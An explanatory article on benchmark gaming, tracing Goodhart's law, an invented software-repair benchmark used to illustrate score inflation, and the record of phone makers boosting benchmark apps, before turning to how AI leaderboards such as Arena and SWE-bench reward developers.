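# Benchmark gaming: what happens to AI leaderboards once they become popular

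## Benchmarks, leaderboards and Goodhart's law

In artificial intelligence, researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their benchmark scores. Both now matter well beyond research. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that chief executives recite their companies' scores to shareholders. Companies therefore benefit from a higher score even if their systems are no more capable than before. Benchmark gaming is any step that raises a score or rank by more than it raises the ability the benchmark's designers want to measure, whether or not the step breaks a rule. Phone makers gamed benchmark apps years before developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots,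 had leaderboards.

The modern benchmark grew out of a funding problem. In 1966, two prominent AI researchers, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of a working visual system. Researchers kept failing to deliver on promises of that size, and the US military's research agency, DARPA, had no good way to tell whether its money had bought any progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts how DARPA responded in the late 1980s by stating a concrete problem, giving everyone the same data to build with, and scoring the results on data that nobody had seen. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a 1987 DARPA speech benchmark showed that the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods, and the result helped bring on a long slump in funding.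 Interest returned in 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs.

### From an ability to a number

Suppose a research group builds a test called RepairTest to measure how well AI systems fix bugs in software they have not seen before.

The group starts with a sample of 200 bugs that programmers reported and fixed in twelve open-source Python projects. For each one, a model receives the original bug report and the code from before the fix, and must repair the code.

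The group then needs a grader to decide whether an answer counts. RepairTest uses software tests, which are small programs that fail on the faulty code and pass once the fault is gone. Other benchmarks use human voters, another AI model, or a program that compares answers with a key. The group also needs a harness, the software that sets the model's prompts, tools, time limit and number of attempts during a test. RepairTest's harness lets the model run the code, stops it after half an hour and allows one attempt per fault.

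The score is then an average. If $g_i$ is 1 when the grader accepts the repair of fault $i$ and 0 when it does not, a model's score on $n$ faults is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i .$$

Model A repairs 140 of the 200 faults and scores 70%, while Model B repairs 134 and scores 67%. A ranks above B on the leaderboard, and the company that made A can announce that it leads the field in software repair.

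That lead is six faults. Suppose the two models differ on thirty faults, with A alone repairing eighteen and B alone repairing twelve. A fair coin tossed thirty times splits at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. So even if nobody games the benchmark, A's higher rank is weak evidence that A is better, though the leaderboard displays it the same way it would if A led by thirty points.

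Sampling error is the easier part of the problem because statisticians know how to handle it. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out when a score is a fair estimate of how a model would do on further tasks from the same source. The sample must be large enough, the tasks must be drawn independently from the same population, and the test data must be independent of the models, which rules out, for example, training a model on the test questions. If these conditions hold, A's 70% is a sound estimate of the share of faults it would repair in an endless supply of faults like those 200.

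Most people use the RepairTest score to judge software repair in general or "coding ability", or to decide whether to hire fewer programmers, not to learn about faults like those 200. Several design choices weaken the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The tasks cover one language, and only faults that somebody had already found, described and fixed. A repair can pass the software tests and still break something they do not cover. The half-hour limit favours quick models over thorough ones.

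How much such gaps matter depends on what the score is used to claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following educational and psychological testing, treat validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. On that view, A's 70% may be good evidence that A can repair small Python faults but poor evidence that it could maintain a bank's payment system. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make a similar criticism of benchmarks that researchers present as measures of general ability. They compare these benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that promises to hold everything in the world. In their view, a finite set of questions cannot represent "language understanding", just as a finite collection, assembled in one place for particular reasons, cannot represent "everything". They object to the claims made for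 such benchmarks but do not deny that benchmarks are useful.

RepairTest's gaps may do little harm while nobody has a stake in the results. Models that are good at repairing software will mostly do well on it, so the score will track ability fairly closely. That correlation can weaken when the ranking starts to matter.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded for moving it. It began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by steering the money supply. Each targeted the measure of the money supply that had, until then, moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals explained some of that, but the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns were worst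 for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The paper, reprinted as Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), examined Britain's troubled experience with a new monetary policy from 1971. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the sentence "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Goodhart also describes two causes of the collapse there. People change their behaviour to meet the target, and the authorities who set it want to show success, so they may ignore manipulation they notice.

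Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached much the same conclusion about social statistics at around the same time, and some formulations of Campbell's law go back to 1969, before Goodhart's remark. In Campbell's version, the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the activity it was introduced to monitor. This distortion of the activity goes beyond Goodhart's remark. Drawing on work by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell described police forces under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed them. The practice distorted sentencing as well as the statistic.

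Campbell's clearest example came from Texarkana, a town on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where schools hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind and paid them according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. They argued, correctly, that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, but most observers still thought the practice was a scandal. Campbell noted that people still disagreed about whether the contractors could properly have drilled pupils on similar questions from other tests. AI researchers now have the same two arguments about training models on a benchmark's own questions and on similar ones.

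The wording most people know came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She wrote "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the growth of auditing in British universities. The sentence concerned examination results, according to *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of research practice. Strathern took the idea from another scholar, Keith Hoskin, who had already named it after Goodhart. Writers often credit her sentence to Goodhart. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of the popular ranking Chatbot Arena, quotes Goodhart's own words at the start of its introduction and then presents Strathern's sentence as the law.

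The two versions also differ in strength. Goodhart wrote that a regularity will *tend* to collapse, whereas in Strathern's version the measure stops being good. Goodhart's law also appears without the qualifier, as in *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), where the regularity "will collapse". The softer wording is a safer starting point for AI benchmarks because it allows for a score that has lost only part of its value. How much a score loses depends on the mechanism, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

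### A scale from honest to dishonest

A company whose model scores 60% on RepairTest can raise that score in many ways, some more honest than others. The most honest is to make the model better at repairing software. A less honest way is narrow specialisation, where the company drills the model on thousands of small Python faults in RepairTest's format, so that it improves at these and hardly at all elsewhere. Selective reporting is less honest again. The company runs the test ten times, or tests ten versions of the model, and publishes only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a handful of companies do this in private. A company can also train on leaked answers, because RepairTest's faults come from public projects and the original fixes are on the internet. The least honest way is to make the number up.

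The table gives invented figures for each step. Ideally, ability would be measured by the model's success at repairing all kinds of software, but nobody can observe that directly. The third column therefore uses the nearest practical substitute, the model's score on a broad set of new bugs, in several languages, that no developer has seen. The model starts at 60% in both score columns.

| Step | Score on RepairTest | Score on fresh, varied faults | Excess, in points |
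|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Narrow specialisation | 70% | 63% | 7 |
| Selective reporting | 64% | 60% | 4 |
| Use of leaked answers | 88% | 60% | 28 |
| Fabricated results | 90% | 60% | 30 |

Every row but the first is benchmark gaming by the definition above, but more dishonest methods do not always produce a larger excess. Drilling a model on Python faults breaks no rule, and most engineers would call it ordinary preparation, yet here it distorts the score more than hiding nine results out of ten. In *Compass and certificate*, an essay on what benchmarks are for, Koyejo observes that training real models toward the tested task also distorts the ranking, even though it is not cheating.

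Intent is hard to establish anywhere between the two ends of the scale. Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, and Hardt stresses that outsiders do not know what those collections contain. If RepairTest's fixes turn up in a model's training data, an engineer may have put them there, or a program that gathers public code may have collected them along with millions of other files without anyone at the company noticing. The model and its scores could be the same in either case. Specialisation is just as ambiguous, since a company that trains its model heavily on Python faults may have RepairTest in mind or may have many customers who write Python. Test results alone will not settle such questions, though internal messages might.

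A score estimates performance on new tasks only if the test data are independent of the model, and an accidental leak destroys that independence as thoroughly as a deliberate one. Either way, a buyer who relies on the 88% in the table gets a model that repairs 60% of fresh faults. Defining gaming by its effect has a drawback, because the word suggests blame and some of the conduct it covers deserves none. But the definition lets researchers look for gaming by comparing scores, without having to establish intent.

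### Score, order and rate of progress

A leaderboard can be wrong about one thing and right about another. It gives an absolute score for each system (A repairs 70% of faults). It gives an order (A is better than B). Read over several years, it also gives a rate of progress (the best score has risen ten points since last year). These fail under different conditions, which a little notation makes clear. Write a model's published score as

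$$S = a + b,$$

where $a$ is the score it would earn on fresh tasks and $b$ is the inflation, from whatever cause.

The absolute score is accurate only if the inflation $b$ is close to zero, but the ranking is much more robust. Suppose model A's true score is 60% and model B's is 55%. If both gain ten points of inflation, the leaderboard shows 70% and 65%, so both scores are wrong but the order is still right. If only B gains the ten points, it overtakes A, 65% to 60%, and the order is wrong. The better of two models stays on top unless the weaker one's extra inflation exceeds the real gap between them. Gaming therefore damages a ranking when it is uneven, and near the top of a leaderboard, where the real gaps are small, a slight difference in inflation can reverse the order.

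Score inflation distorts the measured rate of progress only when it changes over time, since constant inflation cancels out. Suppose A has a true level of 60% and ten points of inflation, and its successor has a true level of 64% and sixteen points. The published score rises from 70% to 80%, but only four of those ten points are real improvement. The ranking can still be correct throughout. Benchmarks can also understate progress. On MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87%, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

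There is evidence that the ranking of models can hold even when their scores do not. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet in 2019, accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed, Koyejo reports. Hardt calls rankings, rather than scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks. Both warn, however, that developers of language models prepare them for a given test to very different degrees, which inflates some scores more than others and can change the ranking.

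Which benchmark errors matter depends on how the reader uses the score. In Koyejo's terms, a researcher choosing between two training methods needs a compass, and can tolerate a wrong absolute score if it still shows which method is better. A regulator deciding whether a system is fit for use needs a certificate, so the absolute score has to be meaningful. This fits interviews Koyejo cites, in which practitioners in every setting used benchmarks to compare models, but those in product and policy work often judged them inadequate for substantive decisions. A forecaster who extends a leaderboard's trend line needs score inflation to stay constant over the years, which researchers can check only by building fresh tests at more than one date.

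## How phone makers gamed benchmark apps

Phone reviewers can measure score inflation by running the same program twice on one phone, under two different names, and comparing the scores. AI researchers have to estimate it by writing new questions, which are never exactly as hard as the old ones. The phone industry's record of benchmark gaming, which begins in 2013 and was still growing in 2026, is therefore unusually well measured.

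A phone benchmark is an app that gives the phone a fixed set of tasks and scores how fast it completes them. Geekbench, made by Primate Labs, mostly tests the main processor (CPU). 3DMark and GFXBench mostly test the graphics processor (GPU), and AnTuTu combines several tests into one score. Reviewers quote these scores, and the apps' publishers use them to rank phones.

### Speed, heat and battery life

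A processor's clock frequency is the number of steps it takes each second. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and that makes speed expensive. A standard approximation is

$$P \approx C V^2 f ,$$

where $P$ is the power the processor draws, $V$ the voltage, $f$ the clock frequency and $C$ a number that depends on the chip and its workload. Suppose an 11% faster clock needs 11% more voltage. Power then rises by about 37%. The extra power drains the battery and turns into heat, which most phones have no fan to remove. When the phone gets too hot, its software slows the clock, a step engineers call thermal throttling.

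A phone's processor changes speed all the time. An idle Samsung Galaxy Note 3 shut down three of its four CPU cores and ran the last one at 300 MHz, about an eighth of its top speed, according to the technology site Ars Technica (2013). When the phone has more work to do, the software turns the cores back on and raises their clock speed in steps.

A benchmark score reflects a phone's everyday performance only if the phone runs the benchmark the way it runs other apps. Manufacturers programmed their firmware, the phone's built-in software, to treat benchmarks differently. Every Android app has an identifier called a package name, such as com.antutu.ABenchMark for AnTuTu, and the firmware checked each app's name against a stored list. When a listed benchmark opened, the firmware turned on all the CPU cores and held them at top speed. On some phones it also ran the GPU at a clock speed unavailable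 to games, or let the chip get hotter before slowing it down. The firmware restored the normal settings when the user closed the app.

### The Galaxy S4 and the Note 3

In July 2013, a user called AndreiF reported on the hardware forum Beyond3D that Samsung's Galaxy S4 reserved its fastest GPU clock speed for certain benchmarks. Klug and Shimpi (2013), in *Looking at CPU/GPU Benchmark Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, checked the claim for the review site AnandTech on the international version of the phone. They read the GPU's clock speed while running different apps and found that it ran at 480 MHz in even the most demanding games, but at 532 MHz in the benchmarks AnTuTu, Quadrant and GLBenchmark 2.5.1.

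GLBenchmark's publisher accidentally created a controlled experiment when it renamed the next version GFXBench 2.7 but kept the low-level tests the same. The new name was not on Samsung's list, and the GPU ran GFXBench at 480 MHz. In a test of how fast the GPU draws triangles, it averaged 43.2 million a second in the old version and 37.9 million in the new one.

The firmware also gave benchmarks an advantage on the CPU, though a milder one. Any app could in principle reach the top CPU speed, but for the listed benchmarks the firmware set the CPU to that speed immediately and kept it there. Klug and Shimpi found the names of several benchmark apps in the firmware, near the label "BenchmarkBooster".

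Samsung replied the next day that it had not set the GPU speeds to improve benchmark results. It said the higher speed was also available to other full-screen apps, including its browser, photo gallery, video player and camera, and that it limited the speed in some games because they might overload the phone. *Update on GPU Optimizations in Galaxy S 4* (Shimpi and Klug, 2013) tested this defence app by app. The browser, gallery and video player never went above 266 MHz. The camera reached 532 MHz during rapid switching between its live filters, but never for more than a second. Only the benchmarks triggered a mode that apparently raised the phone's thermal limits, which let them hold the top speed for a whole test.

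Shimpi and Klug accepted Samsung's reason for slowing games, which was that the extra speed would have produced too much heat and used too much battery. But that is also an argument against the benchmark mode. If running a game at 532 MHz would overload the phone, a score earned at that speed is a poor measure of how the phone plays games.

The Galaxy Note 3 came out that autumn with the same 2.3 GHz Snapdragon 800 chip as LG's G2, but scored far higher. Ars Technica's reviewers made a copy of Geekbench 3, called "Stealthbench", that differed only in its package name. The Note 3 scored 20% higher on the multi-core test in Geekbench than on the same test in Stealthbench. The gap was about the same for other benchmarks they renamed, except Linpack, where it was about 50%.

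They also decoded the list in the Note 3's firmware. All 26 entries were benchmarks, including eight for Samsung's own tests, which made it hard for Samsung to repeat its argument that the boost also served ordinary apps. Samsung may not have needed the boost, because the Note 3 still scored slightly higher than the G2 when the benchmark ran under the false name.

### AnandTech's survey of manufacturers

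Samsung was one of several manufacturers whose devices boosted CPU speed for benchmarks. Shimpi and Klug (2013), in *They're (Almost) All Dirty*, tested thirteen phones, tablets and other devices against seven benchmarks to see whether the CPU jumped to full speed as soon as the benchmark opened. Eight devices, made by Asus, HTC, LG and Samsung, did this for at least one benchmark. Google's Nexus devices, Motorola's phones and Nvidia's Shield did not. Shimpi and Klug wrote that every manufacturer whose devices they had handled, except Apple and Motorola, had shipped at least one device with the boost.

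The lists of targeted benchmarks differed from phone to phone and changed over time. Samsung did not target 3DMark or Geekbench 3 on the Galaxy S4 but targeted both on the Note 3. All eight boosting devices targeted AnTuTu, although AnandTech considered it too poor a test to use. The manufacturers were evidently choosing benchmarks for their popularity rather than their quality. Most of AnandTech's own tests were not targeted, but Shimpi and Klug expected manufacturers to target any that drew more attention.

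Shimpi and Klug estimated that the boost raised scores on their tests by 0 to 5% for CPUs and by less than 10% for graphics. On the Note 3, the CPU test AndEBench scored 4.4% higher than a newer build of it with a different name, though part of that gap came from differences in how the two builds were compiled. The graphics test Basemark X ran 3.3% faster under its real name when it drew to the screen and 10% faster when it did not.

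These figures are well below the 20% that Ars Technica had measured on the same phone a day earlier. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. AnandTech's graph of clock speeds from a Galaxy S4 showed that the boost mainly saved the time the CPU normally spends speeding up, which helps a test made of many short bursts more than a long, steady one. Ars Technica thought its 20% gap was too big for that explanation and suspected that the benchmark mode did something more. Neither outlet settled the question, and a single figure for the boost's effect would be misleading anyway, because the effect depends on the test.

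A boost of even a few per cent could put one phone ahead of its rivals, because several manufacturers were selling phones with the same Qualcomm chip and their unboosted scores were close together. The benefit shrinks when every rival does the same, as had happened with Vellamo, another benchmark, where nearly all the leading phones boosted their scores. Shimpi and Klug thought the benefit to manufacturers wasn't worth the risk of bad press. They had been asking companies since July to drop the practice, and concluded that it was almost impossible to get any one of them to stop first.

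### Delisting, and a quiet period

Benchmark publishers, unlike reviewers, could take a phone out of the ranking. Futuremark, the Finnish company behind 3DMark, already had a rule against software that detects the benchmark and changes how it runs. Futuremark's *3DMark delists Android devices with suspicious scores* (2013) says a device must run the test as it would any other app. The company moved offending devices to the bottom of its list, without a rank or a score. Legit Reviews' *Futuremark Delists Android Mobile Devices For Suspicious 3DMark Scores* reported that the first four were the HTC One, the HTC One Mini, the Note 3 and Samsung's Galaxy Note 10.1 tablet.

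Geekbench's *Combatting Benchmark Boosting* (2014) describes a boost detector inside the app that attached a report to every result users uploaded. Thousands of reports showed the boost on ten devices, five from Samsung and five from Sony, which does not appear in AnandTech's table. The boost began with Android 4.3 on both companies' devices, so Geekbench excluded those devices' Android 4.3 results from its chart and kept the other results.

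Samsung dropped the boost from its Android 4.4 update. In March 2014 Futuremark (2014) tested the updated Galaxy S4 and Note 3, restored both to its rankings, and took credit for the change. But *Benchmark Cheating Strikes Back* (Serrafero and Zimmerman, 2017) credits a combination of public criticism, private conversations and changes to the benchmarks. Some publishers, for example, made their tests longer so that a phone running at full speed would overheat and slow down before the end. Most manufacturers did stop, though nobody can now separate the effects of these causes.

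### The practice returns

In late 2016 and early 2017, staff at XDA Developers, a site for people who modify Android phones, noticed odd CPU behaviour while testing a software update for the OnePlus 3T. They took the phone to Primate Labs and found that its firmware contained the names of six benchmarks. Primate Labs then built a version of Geekbench 4 disguised as a game called "Bob's Mini Golf Putt". The phone's smaller, power-saving cores ran at top speed 87% of the time when the app used its real name, compared with 30% when it was disguised. Serrafero and Zimmerman, who wrote for the site, wondered whether OnePlus had chosen the small cores because anyone looking for a boost would check the big ones.

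They also tried the disguised app on the Meizu Pro 6 and found a much larger gap. The phone appeared to switch off some of its cores in normal use and turn them on for benchmarks. Meizu had already defended this as a way to save power and reduce heat. OnePlus promised to stop targeting benchmarks.

In June of the same year, OnePlus sent reviewers its next phone, the OnePlus 5, with a stronger boost. The January mechanism had set a minimum speed, but XDA Developers found that the new one held the small cores at their maximum, which was enough to lift the phone's scores above those of others with the same chip. The outside of the phone reached about 50°C in a long graphics test. Reviewers around the world were about to publish scores from these units, and few could check them. This time OnePlus said it would keep the mechanism. It dropped it with the next model, the 5T, according to XDA Developers'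 *Huawei P20, Huawei Nova 3, and Honor Play delisted from 3DMark*.

XDA had also run its disguised Geekbench on phones from HTC, Xiaomi, Google, Sony, Huawei and Huawei's sister brand Honor, and BGR reported that it found no cheating. A year later, Huawei and Honor were at the centre of the biggest case so far. XDA's result may have been right when it was published, but it covered only a CPU benchmark, and the 2018 case involved graphics.

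By 2018, AndreiF, the forum user from 2013, was working for AnandTech under his full name, Andrei Frumusanu. In *Huawei & Honor's Recent Benchmarking Behaviour*, Frumusanu and Cutress (2018) describe comparing public benchmarks with private builds from the publishers after getting puzzling results from the Honor Play. In one GFXBench test, the phone drew 127 frames a second at 8.6 watts when it detected the benchmark, and 67 at 4.4 watts when it didn't. The chip was about equally efficient in both cases, but the phone could not get rid of the extra heat for long and soon showed an overheating warning at the higher load.

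Samsung had pushed a chip above the speed that games could use. Huawei instead let its chip reach the advertised speed only in benchmarks and throttled all other apps hard, as Frumusanu explains in *The Raw Benchmark Numbers*. He tested three models with the same chip. They scored almost the same with the benchmark boost on, but with it off they differed clearly, and the largest and most expensive model did best because it had the best cooling. The boost therefore raised the scores and also hid a real difference between the phones that a buyer would want to know about.

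UL, which had bought Futuremark, repeated the comparison with its own private build of 3DMark. Phones scored up to 47% higher on the public version than on the private one (UL, 2018). UL delisted four models, three based on its own tests and one based on AnandTech's.

Two later cases involved different methods. In 2020 AnandTech reported that MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, was supplying phone makers with software that already contained a list of benchmarks to speed up. In 2022 Primate Labs removed four generations of Samsung's Galaxy S phones from Geekbench's rankings because Samsung's software slowed down thousands of games and other apps but not the benchmarks. This skewed comparisons in the same way as speeding up the benchmarks, which Samsung had not done.

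In April 2026, UL Solutions delisted the RedMagic 11 Pro and Pro+, gaming phones from the Chinese company Nubia, from its 3DMark rankings. A YouTuber had noticed unusual results, and UL's *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026) confirms that both phones switched to a faster mode for 3DMark. UL's testers could not find a way to turn this mode off, and they measured more than 50°C on parts of the phones' surfaces. Each publisher controls only its own ranking, so delisting has a limited effect. DonanımHaber's *AnTuTu açıkladı* (2026) reported that Red Magic topped AnTuTu's flagship ranking that August.

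The Vivo X Fold6, a folding phone, came under suspicion five months after the RedMagic delisting. In *Schummelt Vivo bei den Benchmarks?*, a September 2026 article for the German site Notebookcheck, Schmidt reports that 3DMark's stress tests kept stopping after a few rounds. Schmidt first blamed heat, but UL suggested that the phone might be detecting the benchmark and supplied a disguised build, which ran to the end. The phone had apparently boosted its performance when it recognized 3DMark, and the boost made it fail the stress tests.

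### Why a disguised test works

A public benchmark and a disguised copy of it do the same work on the same hardware. If the name is the only difference, and the scores differ by more than repeated runs normally do, the name must be causing the gap. Testers can detect this without reading the firmware or proving what an engineer intended. The table gives the gaps they found this way.

| Device and year | Benchmark | Public score above disguised score | Source |
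|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Note 3, 2013 | Basemark X, on screen | 3.3% | Shimpi and Klug |
| Galaxy Note 3, 2013 | Geekbench 3, all cores | 20% | Ars Technica |
| OnePlus 3T, 2017 | Geekbench 4, all cores | 4% | Serrafero and Zimmerman |
| Meizu Pro 6, 2017 | Geekbench 4, all cores | 61% | Serrafero and Zimmerman |
| OnePlus 5, 2017 | Geekbench 4, all cores | up to 6.5% | XDA Developers |
| Honor Play, 2018 | GFXBench T-Rex | 91% | Frumusanu and Cutress |
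| Huawei and Honor phones, 2018 | 3DMark | up to 47% | UL |
| RedMagic 11 Pro and Pro+, 2026 | 3DMark | up to 24% | UL Solutions |
| Vivo X Fold6, 2026 | 3DMark | over 30% | Schmidt |

The largest gaps come from phones that held back ordinary apps, because there is more room to slow a phone down than to speed up a chip already near its limit. The gaps in the recent cases are also much bigger than those in 2013, when a gain of a few per cent seemed hardly worth the trouble. The rows are not a fair sample of all phones, since testers mostly disguised a benchmark when they already suspected cheating.

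Comparing a benchmark's scores with those of a renamed copy is reliable only if the two builds are identical apart from the name, and AndEBench's were not. Both runs also have to start at a similar temperature, and each build should be run several times. XDA Developers ran Geekbench repeatedly on the OnePlus 5 and showed that the gap between the two builds' scores was too large to be chance. The renamed build has to stay private, or manufacturers will add its name to the lists of apps their phones detect.

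The test could stop working altogether if firmware recognised a benchmark by its workload instead of its name. Shimpi and Klug predicted in 2013 that manufacturers would switch to this method. UL's private builds still exposed phones in 2018 and 2026, so at least some manufacturers had not switched. These results don't show how many others had, because a phone that recognised the workload would pass the test.

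### Is it cheating to show a chip's full speed?

Some manufacturers have argued that these scores are not false. OnePlus said in 2017 that it was not running the chip beyond its rated speed and wanted users to see the phone's "true potential". Nubia made a similar case in 2026. It first described benchmarks as a guide to what a phone could do under heavy load, according to Android Authority's *These gaming phones got busted for cheating* (2026). Two days later, in a statement in Android Authority's *Nubia defends the ethics of REDMAGIC 11 Pro benchmark manipulation* (2026), it added that its phones have a fan and liquid cooling to handle such loads, and that owners can get the same speed in any demanding app by turning on "Diablo Mode".

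This argument has some merit. The scores weren't made up, because the chip did the work in the time the benchmark recorded. Someone comparing two chips may well prefer to see them without a particular phone's limits. App detection also isn't dishonest in itself. Phones have special settings for the camera, and graphics card companies once used detection to slow down FurMark, a stress test that could damage their cards.

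The argument fails because people use a phone benchmark to judge how fast a phone will be when they use it. XDA Developers replied to OnePlus that a speed available only to listed apps does not show this, and benchmark publishers take the same position in their rules. Peak scores could still be fair if every phone ran at its peak and the ranking was labeled that way, but a ranking that mixes boosted and normal phones is no good for comparing chips or phones.

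Huawei also defended itself by saying, in a joint statement published by UL (2018), that its software used artificial intelligence to match the phone's resources to the needs of each situation. But software that responded to the workload would have treated UL's two identical builds alike, and Huawei's did not. Huawei had also said, in a statement carried by Android Authority (2018), that its software switched to "Performance Mode" once it recognised a benchmarking app.

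The second defence was that rivals did it too. Wang Chenglu, who ran software for Huawei's consumer business, told Frumusanu and Cutress that other companies got high scores this way and "Huawei cannot stay silent". He called the practice common in China and named one competitor as the worst offender. Although this doesn't make Huawei's scores more accurate, it is a believable motive, since the 2013 survey had found much the same situation, in which no company wanted to be the only honest one near the top.

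In 2013, Shimpi and Klug had suggested that phone makers either let users control the boost or remove it. By 2018, Meizu had adopted a version of the first option, asking users to confirm the faster mode whenever a benchmark opened. Huawei promised to let all users turn on Performance Mode in the next version of its software, and UL agreed to restore the phones' scores after that. UL allows such modes as long as they are off by default.

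When users can choose the fast mode for any game, its speed is a real feature of the phone, and they can decide whether to accept the extra heat and shorter battery life. The condition about the default matters because most people never change such settings. If the phone turns the mode on by itself for a benchmark, the published score again describes a phone that few people use. Nubia's defence fails because UL's testers could not refuse the faster mode for 3DMark, even though customers could choose Diablo Mode for a game.

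### How far the comparison with AI goes

Several features of the phone cases have close parallels in AI. Companies gamed popular tests such as AnTuTu rather than obscure ones. The leading products' scores without cheating were close together, so a small gain was valuable enough for companies to risk a public scandal. Each company suspected the others of cheating. Outsiders caught them with a test that the companies could not recognise, which is the idea behind a private test set. Exposure worked for a while, but the practice came back, and OnePlus resumed it within five months of promising to stop.

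The comparison is weaker on how gaming affects the product. A phone's boost ends with the test and leaves the customer's phone unchanged, whereas training a model for a benchmark changes the model that customers get. (A company can also enter a different version from the one it releases, which is closer to what the phone makers did.) A model drilled on small Python faults for RepairTest, the invented benchmark from earlier, does get better at repairing such faults, and some customers will value that. The phone cases offer no guidance on how much the training helps with other tasks, because a phone's boost has no effect outside the test.

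This difference also affects how the problem can be fixed. Samsung removed its boost with a software update, and Futuremark could check the result and restore the ranking. An AI developer whose model has learned the benchmark answers would have to retrain it without them, and outsiders would have trouble confirming that it had.

The largest difference between phone and AI benchmarks is how easily an outsider can check the result. A reviewer can run the same program on a phone under ordinary conditions and see what happens, although a phone has no single true speed, since Frumusanu found that normal scores changed with the phone's temperature. Renaming RepairTest would not help if a model had learned the fixes, because the faults would be the same, so a tester would need new ones. If the model then scored 64% instead of 70%, the original score could have been inflated, or the new faults could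 be slightly harder. Even if the new faults were exactly as hard, the score would not show how good the model is at software work in general.

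## Why a popular ranking attracts gaming

Most companies that want to use a language model can't test dozens of them, so they use leaderboards as a shortcut, as do journalists and investors. None of these readers can see what produced a rank. A developer that can raise its score more easily than it can improve its model therefore has a reason to do so, and that reason gets stronger as a high rank becomes more valuable.

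### What a high rank is worth

Developers' launch posts show how much they care about benchmark scores. SWE-bench Verified is a real benchmark that works much like RepairTest, but includes change requests as well as bug reports. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 and stopped endorsing it as a measure of the strongest models in February 2026. Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that, between those dates, OpenAI and Anthropic put their scores on it beside the other headline figures in their release notes. The trade press reported the scores as proof that models were ready for business use, and they appeared in sales decks and executive briefings.

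Developers have kept publishing such scores despite doubting them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported the model's score on a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, with a note that labs had seen evidence of memorization. Anthropic attached a similar footnote to its coding scores for Claude Opus 4.7. These footnotes are more candid than anything the phone makers published, but the companies presumably still expected the scores to help them.

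Buyers look at benchmark rankings, though few seem to rely on them alone. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, surveyed 100 chief information officers and found that companies increasingly used outside benchmarks such as Chatbot Arena as a first filter, then ran their own trials and asked their employees. The report compares this first filter to the "Magic Quadrant", a chart from the research firm Gartner that corporate buyers have long used to shortlist software. The survey came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI, according to The Decoder, and in Arena. A follow-up survey by a16z found that 75% of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its most advanced models, in production. Being ahead of competitors therefore helped Anthropic, but the survey can't separate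 the value of a better model from that of a better rank.

Usage data have the same limitation. Arena shows users two anonymous answers to their question and turns their votes into a score for each model. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) matched these scores with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70% of the text in the matched data. A model with a 150-point lead over another should win about seven votes in ten against it. Good models would attract users even without a published ranking. OpenRouter also carries only part of the world's traffic, and software automatically chooses the model for some of it.

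Arena has itself become a large business. By June 2026 its paid evaluation service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, as Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Its customers include the developers it ranks, who pay for detailed analysis of how users judge their models. People also bet on the ranking. Heiner (2026), in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, describes millions of dollars wagered on Arena results in prediction markets, which gives people outside the AI companies a reason to influence the votes. (Heiner works for Surge AI, which runs a competing leaderboard.)

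The evidence on investors is the weakest. Reiter wrote in 2025, in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, that high positions were worth real money, "especially from investors", but gave no figures. Hardt's remark that chief executives recite scores to shareholders also suggests that scores matter to investors, but it doesn't show that any investor paid more because of one.

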